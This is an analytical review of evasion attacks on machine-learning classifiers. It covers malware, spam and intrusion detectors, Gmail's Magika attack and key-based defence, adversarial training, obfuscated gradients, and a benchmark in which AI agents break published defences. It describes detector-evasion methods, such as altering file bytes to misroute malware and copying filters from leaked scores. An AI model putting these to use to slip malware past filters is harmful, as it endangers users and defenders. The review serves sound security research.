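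*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes feature space, which contains the numbers a classifier takes as input, from problem space, which contains the real objects, such as programs. An attack in feature space may produce numbers that would fool the classifier but that no working program has. Even if such a program exists, there is usually no general way to work back to it from the numbers. The gradient is only a partial guide because it shows how changes to the features affect the score, but not how changes to the file affect its features.

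### A word-counting example

Suppose a newspaper archive sorts articles into "sport" and "finance" by counting words. Each "match" adds 1 to an article's score, each "club" adds 0.5 and each "shares" subtracts 1.5. The program labels the article "sport" if its score is above zero. A football report scores 2, and its writer wants it filed under finance. In feature space, raising the count of "shares" by 1.4 would be enough, because it lowers the score by 2.1. But a real article can't contain a word 1.4 times, so she has to add "shares" twice and write sentences that include it.

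If she adds "Shares in the club rose after the match" twice, the score stays at 2, because in each copy "shares" lowers it by 1.5 and "club" and "match" together raise it by 1.5. Pierazzi and colleagues call unwanted changes like those from "club" and "match" side-effect features. If she adds "Shares rose" twice instead, the score falls to −1 and the report goes under finance. However, readers may notice the odd sentences. And if the archive deletes repeated sentences before it counts words, only one copy remains, the score is 0.5 and the report goes back under sport.

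Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs a problem-space attack to state four constraints:

- available transformations, or which changes the attacker can make (here, adding sentences but not deleting any);
- preserved semantics, or what has to stay the same (the report must still give the right result of the match);
- plausibility, or whether the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it;
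- robustness to preprocessing, or whether the change survives clean-up steps that don't involve machine learning, such as deleting repeated sentences.

No program can decide in general whether two other programs behave identically, so researchers run a set of tests to check whether an altered program still behaves like the original. People often have to judge whether the altered input is plausible.

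Written as an optimisation problem, the attack is to

minimise f(φ(T(z))) = f(x + δ* + η), subject to the four constraints.

Here z is the original object, T is the sequence of changes to it, and φ extracts its features. The original features are x, the change the attacker wanted is δ*, and the side effects are η. The function f is negative when the classifier outputs the target class. In the first attempt on the football report, δ* was the extra "shares" and η was the extra "club" and "match". With software, the same addition can have different side effects in different programs, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

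Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that real objects impose. Such a feature-space attack guarantees that a real one exists if the attacker can produce every permitted combination of feature values. Someone who edits a digital image can do this, so success in feature space is much stronger evidence of a real threat for images than for software.

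### Malware and the size of a change

These constraints make attacks harder, but attackers no longer have to keep changes small, an important limit in image research. An attacker can alter a malicious file a great deal as long as it still works, because it doesn't have to resemble its earlier version. If an analyst inspects the file, it does have to look like a normal one. Sheatsley and colleagues argue that distance measures designed around human vision are meaningless for such data, and they count the changed features instead.

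Biggio and colleagues also counted changes in their 2013 PDF experiment. They collected 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files and made five random splits into equal training and test sets. They represented each file by how often each of about 100 PDF format keywords occurred in it. Removing content can easily corrupt a PDF, so the attack could only add keywords, with a limit of 50 in total. The researchers set each detector to wrongly flag 0.5% of the harmless files and measured how many malicious files it missed.

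The attack nearly always evaded a linear support vector machine by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The non-linear version withstood more changes. The search at first stalled where the neural networks' score was almost flat, which made them seem much more robust. Once the researchers added the pull towards legitimate examples described earlier, the attack evaded the networks far more often. An attacker without access to the detector did only slightly worse, using a surrogate trained on 100 files that the detector had labelled.

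*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits these results as the first to show that non-linear malware detectors can be vulnerable. In Pierazzi's terms, though, this was a feature-space attack with one realistic constraint. Biggio and colleagues changed the keyword counts and considered it straightforward to alter the files to match, but they did not report building any altered files or checking that such files still worked.

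Pierazzi and colleagues altered real programs. They used about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, and attacked DREBIN, a linear model, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version whose weights are spread more evenly, with full knowledge of both detectors. Spam researchers had proposed the same defence years earlier. The attack could only add material, and Pierazzi's team designed it to leave the app's behaviour unchanged. Every altered app that their prototype built evaded the detector, but this 100% success rate excludes the apps on which the prototype failed. Their only practical check that the altered apps still worked was to install and run them on an emulator.

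Evading Sec-SVM took more feature changes than evading DREBIN, but the apps that evaded each detector had similar overall statistics. Counting changed features had therefore overstated Sec-SVM's protection. Even without an attack, the hardened Sec-SVM detected only 4,108 of 5,952 malicious test apps, while DREBIN detected 5,330. Both were research detectors, not products in use.

### The dispute over network intrusion detection

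A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic and alerts administrators when the traffic looks malicious. Research versions often classify traffic by summary figures for each connection, such as its duration and the number of packets and bytes sent. An intruder controls only some of these figures, because the other computer determines the size and timing of its replies.

Chernikova and Oprea designed FENCE to respect such limits. When it changes one feature, it also updates the features that depend on it, so that totals, minimums and maximums stay consistent. They tested it on traffic recorded at a Czech university, which included traffic from a botnet, a group of infected computers controlled by one person. The attack could only add connections. Their neural network had detected 397 of 407 malicious samples. When the attacker had full knowledge of that network, FENCE succeeded 99%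 of the time at an L2 distance of 16, with at most 12 added connections.

They also measured the chance that the network gives a random malicious sample a higher score than a random harmless one. This was 0.98 without an attack, 0.93 at a distance of 8, 0.77 at 10 and 0.12 at 12. Increasing the distance allowed to the attacker from 8 to 12 thus turned a good detector into one that usually gave the harmless sample the higher score.

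Sheatsley and colleagues found similar results in 2020 on two other network traffic datasets. Attacks that obeyed the rules succeeded over 95% of the time, about as often as attacks on images. Even when the attacker could change only five randomly chosen features, about half the attempts worked.

A year later, the same lead author argued nearly the opposite, that constraints make a classifier naturally more robust. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) studied network intrusion and phishing data. They found that up to 82% of the examples from standard attacks broke the rules of the data, and that enforcing the rules raised accuracy by up to 34%. The 82% is consistent with the earlier results, because the standard attacks ignored the rules, while the 2020 attacks obeyed them from the start. The gain in accuracy is harder to reconcile with the 2020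 attacks' success rate of over 95%.

One possible reason is that the outcome depends on which rules the researchers enforce, and both teams inferred their rules largely from data. The 2021 method starts with every possible rule and deletes each one that a real record breaks. If two yes-or-no features are either both on or both off in every record, the remaining rules require them to match. A legitimate combination that happens to be missing from the data therefore counts as forbidden, which makes evasion look harder than it is. To limit this problem, Sheatsley and colleagues used the loosest rules their method could learn.

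The strongest scepticism comes from elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, first posted in 2023 and revised in March 2026. They point out that an outsider can't see or edit the numbers inside a detection system and has to guess which features it uses. She also can't query it as she could an online image classifier, because its alerts go to administrators. An attacker who had broken in far enough to read its output could find out what works by trial and error and would hardly need gradients. They add that researchers who publish attacks rarely check that the altered traffic still does its harm.

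A search of research since 2022 for attacks that avoid these objections found three that were partly practical. The first adds random padding to traffic without knowledge of the detector, but the padding can make the traffic easier to detect. The second infers the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times, which also vary for unrelated reasons. The third trains a surrogate model of the detector, but its inventors assumed that the attacker had access to half of the detector's training data.

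elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether regular retraining protects a detector. They retrained three models daily on a public dataset and attacked them with gradients that were current, one day old or two days old. Their graphs show accuracy and a related score, but the attack altered harmless traffic too, so these figures mix missed intrusions with false alarms. An intruder cares more about the share of malicious traffic that the detector still catches, which the table gives for projected gradient descent.

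| Detector | No attack | Current gradients | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Attacks that used old gradients clearly worked less well, but the fully connected network still missed about one malicious sample in seven after two days. The convolutional network was never easy to evade, and its accuracy fell to 58% mainly because the attack caused false alarms. The linear model's complete recovery is surprising, since adversarial examples usually transfer well between similar models with overlapping training data. The test covered only three days of one dataset. Its attacks also ignored protocol rules when changing features, so the test is weak evidence about attacks like FENCE.

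In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy argued in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* that a simpler design removes much of the vulnerability. The best of the roughly 2,200 configurations they tried had one hidden layer, about 30 features and the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input. At ε = 0.5, attacks on this design succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with over 50% for deeper ReLU networks trained on adversarial examples.

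However, they attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, in which the gradient is often zero and gives the attack no direction. The neural networks in the 2013 PDF experiment looked robust for much the same reason until the researchers improved the attack. All the attacks in the 2026 test used gradients, so the simple design might do worse against an attack that doesn't.

The two sides mostly address different questions. FENCE and the 2020 study provide good evidence that traffic records can obey the rules and still fool a detector, and that someone who knows the model can find such records. elShehaby and Matrawy doubt that an outsider would know enough to do this, though they say explicitly that they don't consider such attacks harmless. Their doubts seem reasonable to me for white-box attacks, but they rest more on argument than on measurement. None of these experiments sent altered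 traffic across a live network.

### Digit images and spam messages

*Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) compares a small network for handwritten digits with a text-message spam classifier that uses DistilBERT, a compact language model. On unaltered inputs, the digit network was 98.63% accurate and the spam classifier 98.75%. Projected gradient descent reduced the digit network's accuracy to 32.47% at ε = 0.15 and to 0.41% at ε = 0.30, with ε measured on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

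The researchers altered a handful of spam text messages by swapping some letters for similar-looking characters, inserting spaces and adding a polite closing phrase. None of the messages changed from "spam" to "legitimate". The classifier had initially labelled one of them legitimate, but recognised it as spam after the letter swaps.

Vulnerability may depend strongly on the type of data, as Hummel and colleagues conclude, but their comparison can't establish this because the attacks differed as much as the data did. The image attack used the gradient to compute a separate change for each digit, whereas the text changes were fixed in advance without using the classifier. The closest equivalent for images would be random noise, which is also a weak attack. Hummel and colleagues acknowledge that the text experiment was a limited check, and cite earlier research in which carefully chosen edits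 to letters and words misled text classifiers, including ones based on BERT, the larger model from which DistilBERT derives.

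## Published tests against deployed malware and email filters

The malware detectors and spam filters in the previous section were research models, but a few researchers have also attacked filters that companies were selling or running at the time. The fullest account is *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, who worked for Google and Google DeepMind, attacked part of Gmail's defence against malicious attachments and then helped to repair it. Several of them had built the model they attacked.

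### A model that chooses the scanner

Thorough malware scanners need too much time and computing power to run on every attachment, so Gmail checks files in stages. A fast program first looks for known malware. If it finds none, other software identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type, such as PDFs or Windows programs. Magika, a neural network used in this second stage, outputs only a file type and has no role in deciding whether a file is malicious.

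In *Magika* (2024), Yanick Fratantonio and colleagues introduced a model that identifies file types, and reported an average accuracy of about 99% on 113 types. Gmail's attachment scanner processes hundreds of billions of files a week. They estimate that Magika sends several million files a day to its Microsoft Office malware scanners that older methods of identifying file types would not have sent.

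A routing error can let malware through even when every scanner works as designed. Suppose Gmail's PDF scanner catches 98% of malicious PDFs, while its scanner for Windows programs catches only 10% of them because it looks for different things. If an attacker gets 90 of 100 malicious PDFs sent to the Windows scanner, Gmail catches about 19 of the 100 instead of 98.

The *Magika* paper warned that attackers might mislead the model with small changes to a file, and that making it resilient would take significant work. Gmail added the model to its other file-type checks because it was more accurate on many important types. For those types, Gmail's security came to depend on a model that was not designed to withstand attack.

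### Thirteen changed bytes

Google had published Magika's parameters, and Gmail was using the same ones. Anyone could therefore compute a white-box attack on a production system.

Nasr and colleagues tested Magika on 1,130 files, ten of each of the 113 types. At first they ignored whether an altered file would still open. Changing five bytes made the model misidentify 90% of the files, and changing fewer than three was enough for over half.

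Many of those changes would have broken the file, so the researchers ran a second test that allowed only changes that kept the file valid. It covered seven common formats (PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG, JavaScript and Linux programs). The attack succeeded in 90% of cases with 13 changed bytes, and in every case with no limit on the number. Office documents needed the most changes.

The attack altered 13 bytes, a tiny part of most files but just under 1% of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads from each one. As with other malware, an attacker has little reason to keep the number of altered bytes low. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and use the count mainly to compare defences. They confirmed that altered malware still did its harm, but only for the files in their Gmail demonstration, and did not check this exhaustively across formats.

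### The demonstration on Gmail

These figures measure success against the model alone. To test the whole system, the researchers altered a malicious PDF and sent it through Gmail to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it. The Gmail team had given permission, and the researchers sent no malware to anyone else.

Gmail has other rules for handling attachments, which often block a file or send it to the right scanner whatever Magika's output is. The researchers had to get around these rules too, which made the attachment less likely to open normally on the recipient's computer. They also chose a PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect, so that the check for known malware would not stop it. They describe one delivered file and give no success rate for the complete attack, so the 90% figure applies to Magika, not to Gmail.

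### Defences that more computing power overcame

The simplest repair was to stop using the published model. If Google retrains the same design from a different random starting point, the new model has different parameters, and the attacker has to rely on transfer. Changing 10 bytes succeeded 35% of the time against a retrained copy, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the model itself.

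But an attacker can train copies too. Nasr and colleagues collected about 20 million files from sources like those used for Magika and trained surrogate models on them. Examples that fooled several surrogates transferred much better to the target, as Liu and colleagues had found with photographs. With enough surrogates, the attack became almost as effective as one computed directly on the target.

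Using a different architecture for the private model also reduced transfer, until the attacker trained a varied group of surrogates. Having the private model read a different selection of bytes from each file helped more, but groups of up to 4,096 surrogates still raised the success rate above 90%. An attacker who first probed the target to learn about its selection needed less computing power, though still more than for an ordinary transfer attack.

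They also tried training on adversarial examples. When the training examples had up to 10 changed bytes, accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97%, and with 15 it fell below 90%. If accuracy on real attachments also fell by two percentage points, Gmail would misidentify billions more files a week. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had allowed for still succeeded nearly every time.

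Another defence adjusted the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's. In the formula by Demontis and colleagues described earlier, this lowers the cosine that determines how much of an attack transfers. The defence had little effect on accuracy, but an attacker who knew about it could make her own adjusted copies and recover much of her attack's lost effectiveness.

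### Scrambling the input with a secret key

An attacker could approximate the private model in all these defences by training enough variants. The researchers therefore looked for a way to create far more possible variants than anyone could train. Their chosen defence scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before passing them to the private model, which learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker who knows the whole method but not the key can't work out how a change to the file will alter the model's input. She can train surrogates with keys of her own, but they learn from differently scrambled data.

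The scrambling uses one round of AES, a standard encryption algorithm that normally has at least ten. Each round spreads the effect of a small change more widely, so with full encryption a single altered bit would transform the model's input. Accuracy fell significantly as the researchers added rounds, but one round reduced it only a little and still gave strong protection. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, or under 28 hours of processor time per 100 billion files.

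To test the defence, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker 512 surrogate models, trained with different keys. When the attacker changed 50 bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. Some of these successes may not have been due to transfer, because changing many bytes at random also causes the model to make mistakes.

The 20% figure applies only to attackers who work from surrogate models. The researchers say an attacker could still evade the model with full access to the system, or by testing enough changes on the model directly. They designed both the defence and the test, so an independent attempt to break the defence would be useful. Google has deployed the defence in Gmail, and the researchers report that none of the attacks in their paper still work there.

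### Whether to publish a production model

In the view of Nasr and colleagues, publishing a model that a company also uses in production makes attacks easier, but it also lets security researchers study a real system and develop better defences. The Gmail study is fairly weak evidence for this benefit, because its team worked for Google and could probably have studied the model even if it had been secret.

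Their more useful conclusion is that a company can publish one version and run another. They argue that if the private version has a defence like theirs, the public one gives an attacker "no advantage". The test with 512 surrogates supports a slightly weaker claim, that the advantage is small for an attacker with those resources. They published the defence code but withheld the attack code.

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, advises companies to limit the release of production models. Gmail's new arrangement is consistent with that advice because the published model is no longer the one in production. Google still releases Magika openly. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports over a million monthly downloads and describes a version that recognises more than 200 file types.

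### Cylance's antivirus model

ATLAS also includes several older tests of security products, which MITRE classifies as exercises rather than incidents. NIST says in its 2025 taxonomy that the demonstrations listed there did not result in attacks in the wild.

In the best documented of these tests, Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, announced a "universal bypass" of CylancePROTECT on 18 July 2019. This antivirus product, owned by BlackBerry, used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. Skylight's researchers had found that the model gave too much weight to features associated with one legitimate program. An attacker could add such features to malware without rewriting it, and the model would then usually classify it as harmless.

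Reports differ on how often this worked. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes Skylight as saying it worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives over 83% for the larger sample. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, put the rate at about 85% and reported that Cylance's own tests found 50%. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) says that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

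Skylight withheld some details but published its findings without giving the company time to prepare a fix. Three days later, BlackBerry (2019) replied that the bypass was not universal and affected only one of the product's anti-malware components, in certain circumstances. It announced three changes:

- The software that extracts features from a file would check for signs of tampering.
- The model would detect when certain features had a disproportionate influence.
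- The model would no longer use the features that were easiest to manipulate.

BlackBerry had already fixed the part of the product that ran on its own servers, and it updated customers' computers automatically. On 2 August, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, directed users to the patch and additional workarounds in an alert titled *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019).

CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but doubted it had solved the underlying problem. It thought the remaining features almost certainly still allowed an attacker to mislead the model. It inferred this partly from attacks on image classifiers, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made such attacks harder. It advised customers to add other layers of detection, and developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside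 machine learning.

BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, a company that tests security products, to test the updated version against the attack. SE Labs altered widespread malware of several types, using Skylight's techniques and some others. According to BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), the product's machine-learning features detected every variation. The announcement doesn't give the number of files tested, so it is good evidence that the fix stopped the known attack but offers little evidence about CERT/CC's broader doubt.

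### Proofpoint's spam scores

Also in 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security demonstrated an attack on Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial email filter. They did not have its model, but they could collect the spam scores that the product recorded in message headers. NIST's vulnerability entry, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), explains that an attacker could use these scores to train a copy of the model and learn from it how to write emails that score better. Papernot's surrogates used the same idea, but with labels instead of scores.

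MITRE describes the result as a bypass of the live system. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much the researchers bypassed. It says they copied an intermediate score from one spam engine, which the product did not use directly to block spam and did not use at all to detect malware. Most customers also had a newer engine that updated its scoring continuously and separately for each recipient, which Proofpoint says makes it immune to this kind of copying. The company rated the flaw's severity 3.7 out of 10.

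Even so, Proofpoint listed every version of the product as affected and advised customers to change a setting so that outsiders would not receive the scores. Customers could also remove the scores from messages, which the company said would not weaken the filter. None of these accounts gives a success rate for the altered emails, so it is hard to tell how many would have reached an inbox. Proofpoint's argument about its other defences is plausible, but the advisory reports no test of it.

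### Companies that tested their own detectors

AI researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, ran two tests on the company's own kind of technology that ATLAS dates to 2020. One targeted a detector for command-and-control traffic, the messages that infected computers exchange with whoever controls them. The researchers repeatedly altered a sample and queried the model until it no longer detected the sample. ATLAS lists the company's malware detection system as the target, but according to its description, the team built a separate model with training data and performance similar to the production model's. The test therefore shows that this type of model is vulnerable, but only suggests that the company's product was.

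The second test targeted a detector for internet addresses that botnets generate automatically. The team evaded it with a general method for altering the addresses, which MITRE says also works against most machine-learning detectors of this kind. The entry gives no success rate for either claim.

ATLAS records no fix for either detector. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, has described a detector for one kind of command-and-control traffic that it trained on adversarial examples to resist evasion, but doesn't present this as a response to the earlier tests.

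In 2021, the antivirus company Kaspersky also attacked one of its own malware-detection models. Its researchers knew the model's features but did not use its parameters, and most of their altered malware evaded detection. Some antivirus products compute these features on the customer's computer before sending them to the company's servers, so an outsider might be able to discover the features.

### What the testers knew and which part failed

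| Test | What the testers knew | Part they attacked | Effect on the whole product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magika in Gmail, before the fix | The production model's parameters | File-type identification | Gmail delivered one malicious file, under special conditions |
| Cylance | What they learned by analysing the product | The neural network that classifies programs | Antivirus detection failed for most files tried; no figures for the product's other protections |
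| Proofpoint | Spam scores from message headers | One spam engine | MITRE reports a bypass; Proofpoint disputes its extent |
| Palo Alto Networks, control traffic | How to build a similar model, and its answers to queries | A stand-in for the production model | Not tested |
| Palo Alto Networks, botnet addresses | Not stated, but the technique was general | The address detector | No figures |
| Kaspersky | The features but not the parameters | One malware model | No figures |

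These cases partly weaken elShehaby and Matrawy's objection that an outsider rarely knows enough about a detector to attack it. Without inside access, Skylight learned enough about Cylance's model by studying the product, and Silent Break Security learned enough about Proofpoint's from the scores it revealed. The objection may still hold for the network intrusion detectors it was about, but it doesn't apply equally to every security product.

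The fixes also differ in how much they depend on secrecy. Proofpoint's recommended settings remove the attacker's source of information but do not make the spam engine harder to fool. Gmail's defence requires only the key and the private model to be secret, so Google can publish the method. BlackBerry changed the model and the software around it, which should help even against an attacker who has studied the product, although CERT/CC expected such an attacker to find other features to manipulate.

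The evidence is weakest on how often a complete product fails. Cylance's customers also had protections that monitored memory and controlled scripts, and the published success rates don't show whether these would have stopped the malware once it ran. Even for Gmail, the case with the most data, nobody has published the share of altered malware that would pass every check and still work on the recipient's computer.

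## Defences and how they are tested

Gmail's defence depends on a secret key. Most research on defences assumes a harder case, a white-box attacker constrained only by the perturbation limit. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approaches as training the classifier on adversarial examples (adversarial training), adding a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, and cleaning each input before classifying it. Of these, adversarial training has held up best.

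### Training on adversarial examples

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done the most damage she can to each image:

minimise over θ: E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

Here E is the average over the training images x and their correct classes y, and S is again the set of permitted perturbations. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training, so researchers call this a min-max problem. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, credit the idea to Goodfellow and colleagues and this version to Mądry and colleagues.

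Nobody can find the exact maximum for a deep network, so the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent:

1. Take a small batch of training images and their correct labels.
2. Keep the parameters fixed and attack each image, often for about ten steps, to find a perturbation within the limit that raises the loss.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered images, still using the correct labels.
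4. Adjust the parameters to lower that loss.
5. Discard the altered images and repeat with the next batch. The attack has to start afresh each time, because perturbations that misled the old parameters may not mislead the new ones.

The linear classifier with 10,000 pixels shows how adversarial training changes a model. Its cat picture scored 0.5, and the worst permitted perturbation lowered the score to 0. The loss for this picture is therefore 0.47 in ordinary training and 0.69, the loss of a coin toss, in adversarial training. An attacker can change the score more when the weights are larger, so adversarial training can lower the loss by shrinking any weight that helps less on average than the attacker can make it hurt. The classifier then relies less on features that Ilyas and colleagues describe as useful but not robust, which is one reason to expect it to become less accurate on ordinary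 images.

### What adversarial training costs

Training with a ten-step attack requires eleven gradient calculations per batch instead of one. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) reports measured times for a mid-sized network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The table shows some of its results, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

| Training method | Hours | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
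|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.9 | 78.89% | 0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 10 steps | 24.2 | 58.56% | 25.70% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 40.5 | 61.14% | 27.17% |
| N-FGSM, 1 step | 3.5 | 58.85% | 25.34% |
| FGSM-CKPT, 1 step | 8.2 | 60.66% | 3.16% |

The times are only a rough guide because the training schedules probably differed. N-FGSM finished faster than ordinary training, even though it does more work per batch. Still, a good one-step method came within half a percentage point of the ten-step method in much less time.

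The last row shows the danger of one-step training. The network can learn to resist the one-step attack it trains on but remain vulnerable to stronger ones, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. This is easy to miss because accuracy on clean images stays high. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports one network trained for ε = 16 that classified 74.61% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but none of the attacked ones.

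*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that collapsed in half its runs until its designers added a safeguard. With the safeguard, none of four runs on a small CIFAR-10 network collapsed. Robust accuracy under a strong attack averaged 50.44%, compared with 50.51% for multi-step training. The extra computing time that multi-step training needs may therefore be avoidable, at least for small networks.

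The loss of ordinary accuracy has been harder to reduce. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinarily trained ones. When matched with ordinary models of exactly the same architecture, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on clean images for CIFAR-10, 14.0 points for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points for ImageNet. Some of this gap may come from other differences in training, because the ordinary figures came from published papers and model collections. But of the 184 robust models that had at least an approximate match, only two were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point.

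### Why so many defences failed when retested

Carlini and Wagner got past ten published detection methods in 2017. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR conference and found that seven relied on gradients that misled the attack. They defeated six of these completely and one partly. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in 2020. By 2025, later analysis had shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to Carlini and colleagues.

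Most of the ICLR defences had looked strong because gradient attacks stopped working on them. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the calculated gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The network behind the rounding is as easy to fool as before. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients obfuscated, and found three causes:

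- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because of a step like rounding. The researchers ran the defence normally but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient.
- Stochastic gradients vary because the defence makes random changes to the input or the network. Averaging over many random draws, as in the design of the 3D-printed turtle, recovers a usable direction.
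- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence processes the image in a long loop, so that the numbers shrink towards zero or grow out of control. The researchers rewrote the problem to search directly among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

Against these attacks, four of the seven defences had an accuracy of 0% on their own, and two others had 5% and 9%. The seventh, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55%. The remaining two of the nine used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients in the version by Mądry and colleagues. Its measured accuracy has barely changed under years of new attacks, which is rare in this field. Mądry's group originally reported 45.8% on CIFAR-10, Athalye and colleagues measured 47%, and a later test with AutoAttack gave 44.04%.

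Several checks can help researchers tell whether an attack failed because it was weak rather than because the defence works. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and an attacker who knows the model should do at least as well as one who does not. Random search should not find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed. The success rate should also rise with ε, the maximum size of the change to the image, and reach 100% when the size is unlimited, because the attacker can then replace the image entirely.

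Passing these checks doesn't prove that a defence works, because a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. The designers of the nine ICLR defences had all argued that their defences resisted attackers with full knowledge. For many of the defences that Tramèr's group broke, the designers had already run adaptive tests but had not adapted them enough.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

AutoAttack made the standard tests more reliable. According to *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), obfuscated gradients are unlikely to inflate accuracy measured with AutoAttack because it includes the Square Attack. AutoAttack also finds more errors than projected gradient descent alone. One CIFAR-10 network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* had an accuracy of 51.31% against 50 steps of projected gradient descent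 and 42.43% against AutoAttack.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank defended models and records a lower accuracy where a more specialised attack reduces it further. The table gives a leading model for each dataset. The CIFAR-10 entry comes from the leaderboard in April 2026, and the others come from Bunzel's comparison. Robust accuracy is always measured against AutoAttack, and the parameter counts are approximate.

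| Dataset and limit per pixel | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels of 255 | WideResNet-94-16, 366 million parameters | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse, 267 million | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | Swin-L with MeanSparse, 197 million | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

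Even the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench loses 20 percentage points of accuracy to perturbations of at most 8 brightness levels. An ordinary network on the same leaderboard falls from 94.78% to 0%. Accuracy under attack has risen considerably since Mądry's 44.04%, but this took a much larger network and 300 million extra synthetic training images. The newest models on RobustBench date from 2024, so a stronger one may exist elsewhere, particularly for ImageNet.

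The two MeanSparse figures may be too high. MeanSparse is a component added to a network after adversarial training to suppress small variations in its internal features. On CIFAR-10 it raised the top model's score against AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the component reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the score without it. With MeanSparse, another network's score rose from 71.07% to 72.08% against AutoAttack but fell to 68.94% against an adapted attack. AutoAttack can overestimate robustness by much more. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All scored 18.50% against it, and further attacks, including 30 restarts of the Square Attack, reduced this to 7.40%.

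*DIGN* (2026) reports 76.11% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, higher than anything on RobustBench, with a much smaller network that uses noise to resist attacks. There is some reason for caution, because an attack with an L2 limit lowered accuracy on a wider version of the network only from 82.09% to 82.07%. A drop that small could mean that the network is extremely robust to such changes or that the attack stalled. The most important test of a noise-based defence is an attack that averages over the noise.

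Larger networks and more data are unlikely to close the gap with human performance soon. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the top CIFAR-10 model, estimates that matching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. This estimate assumes current training methods, and better ones could reduce it. In the paper's small human study, people classified about 90% of the attacked images correctly. The attacks had changed the other 10% so much that the original label no longer fitted, so a score of 100% would not be desirable.

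### Letting AI systems test the defences

Retesting a defence takes expert time because each defence needs its own attack. Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark to measure whether AI agents could do this work. They began with 211 papers that came with code, but most of the code would not run after a few hours of effort, often because it depended on outdated software. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 defences rewritten as clear teaching exercises.

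An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, which it must alter within a fixed limit. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones. In the final version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that the best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4, the strongest single model they mention, broke 79% and 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, broke nearly as many of the exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences.

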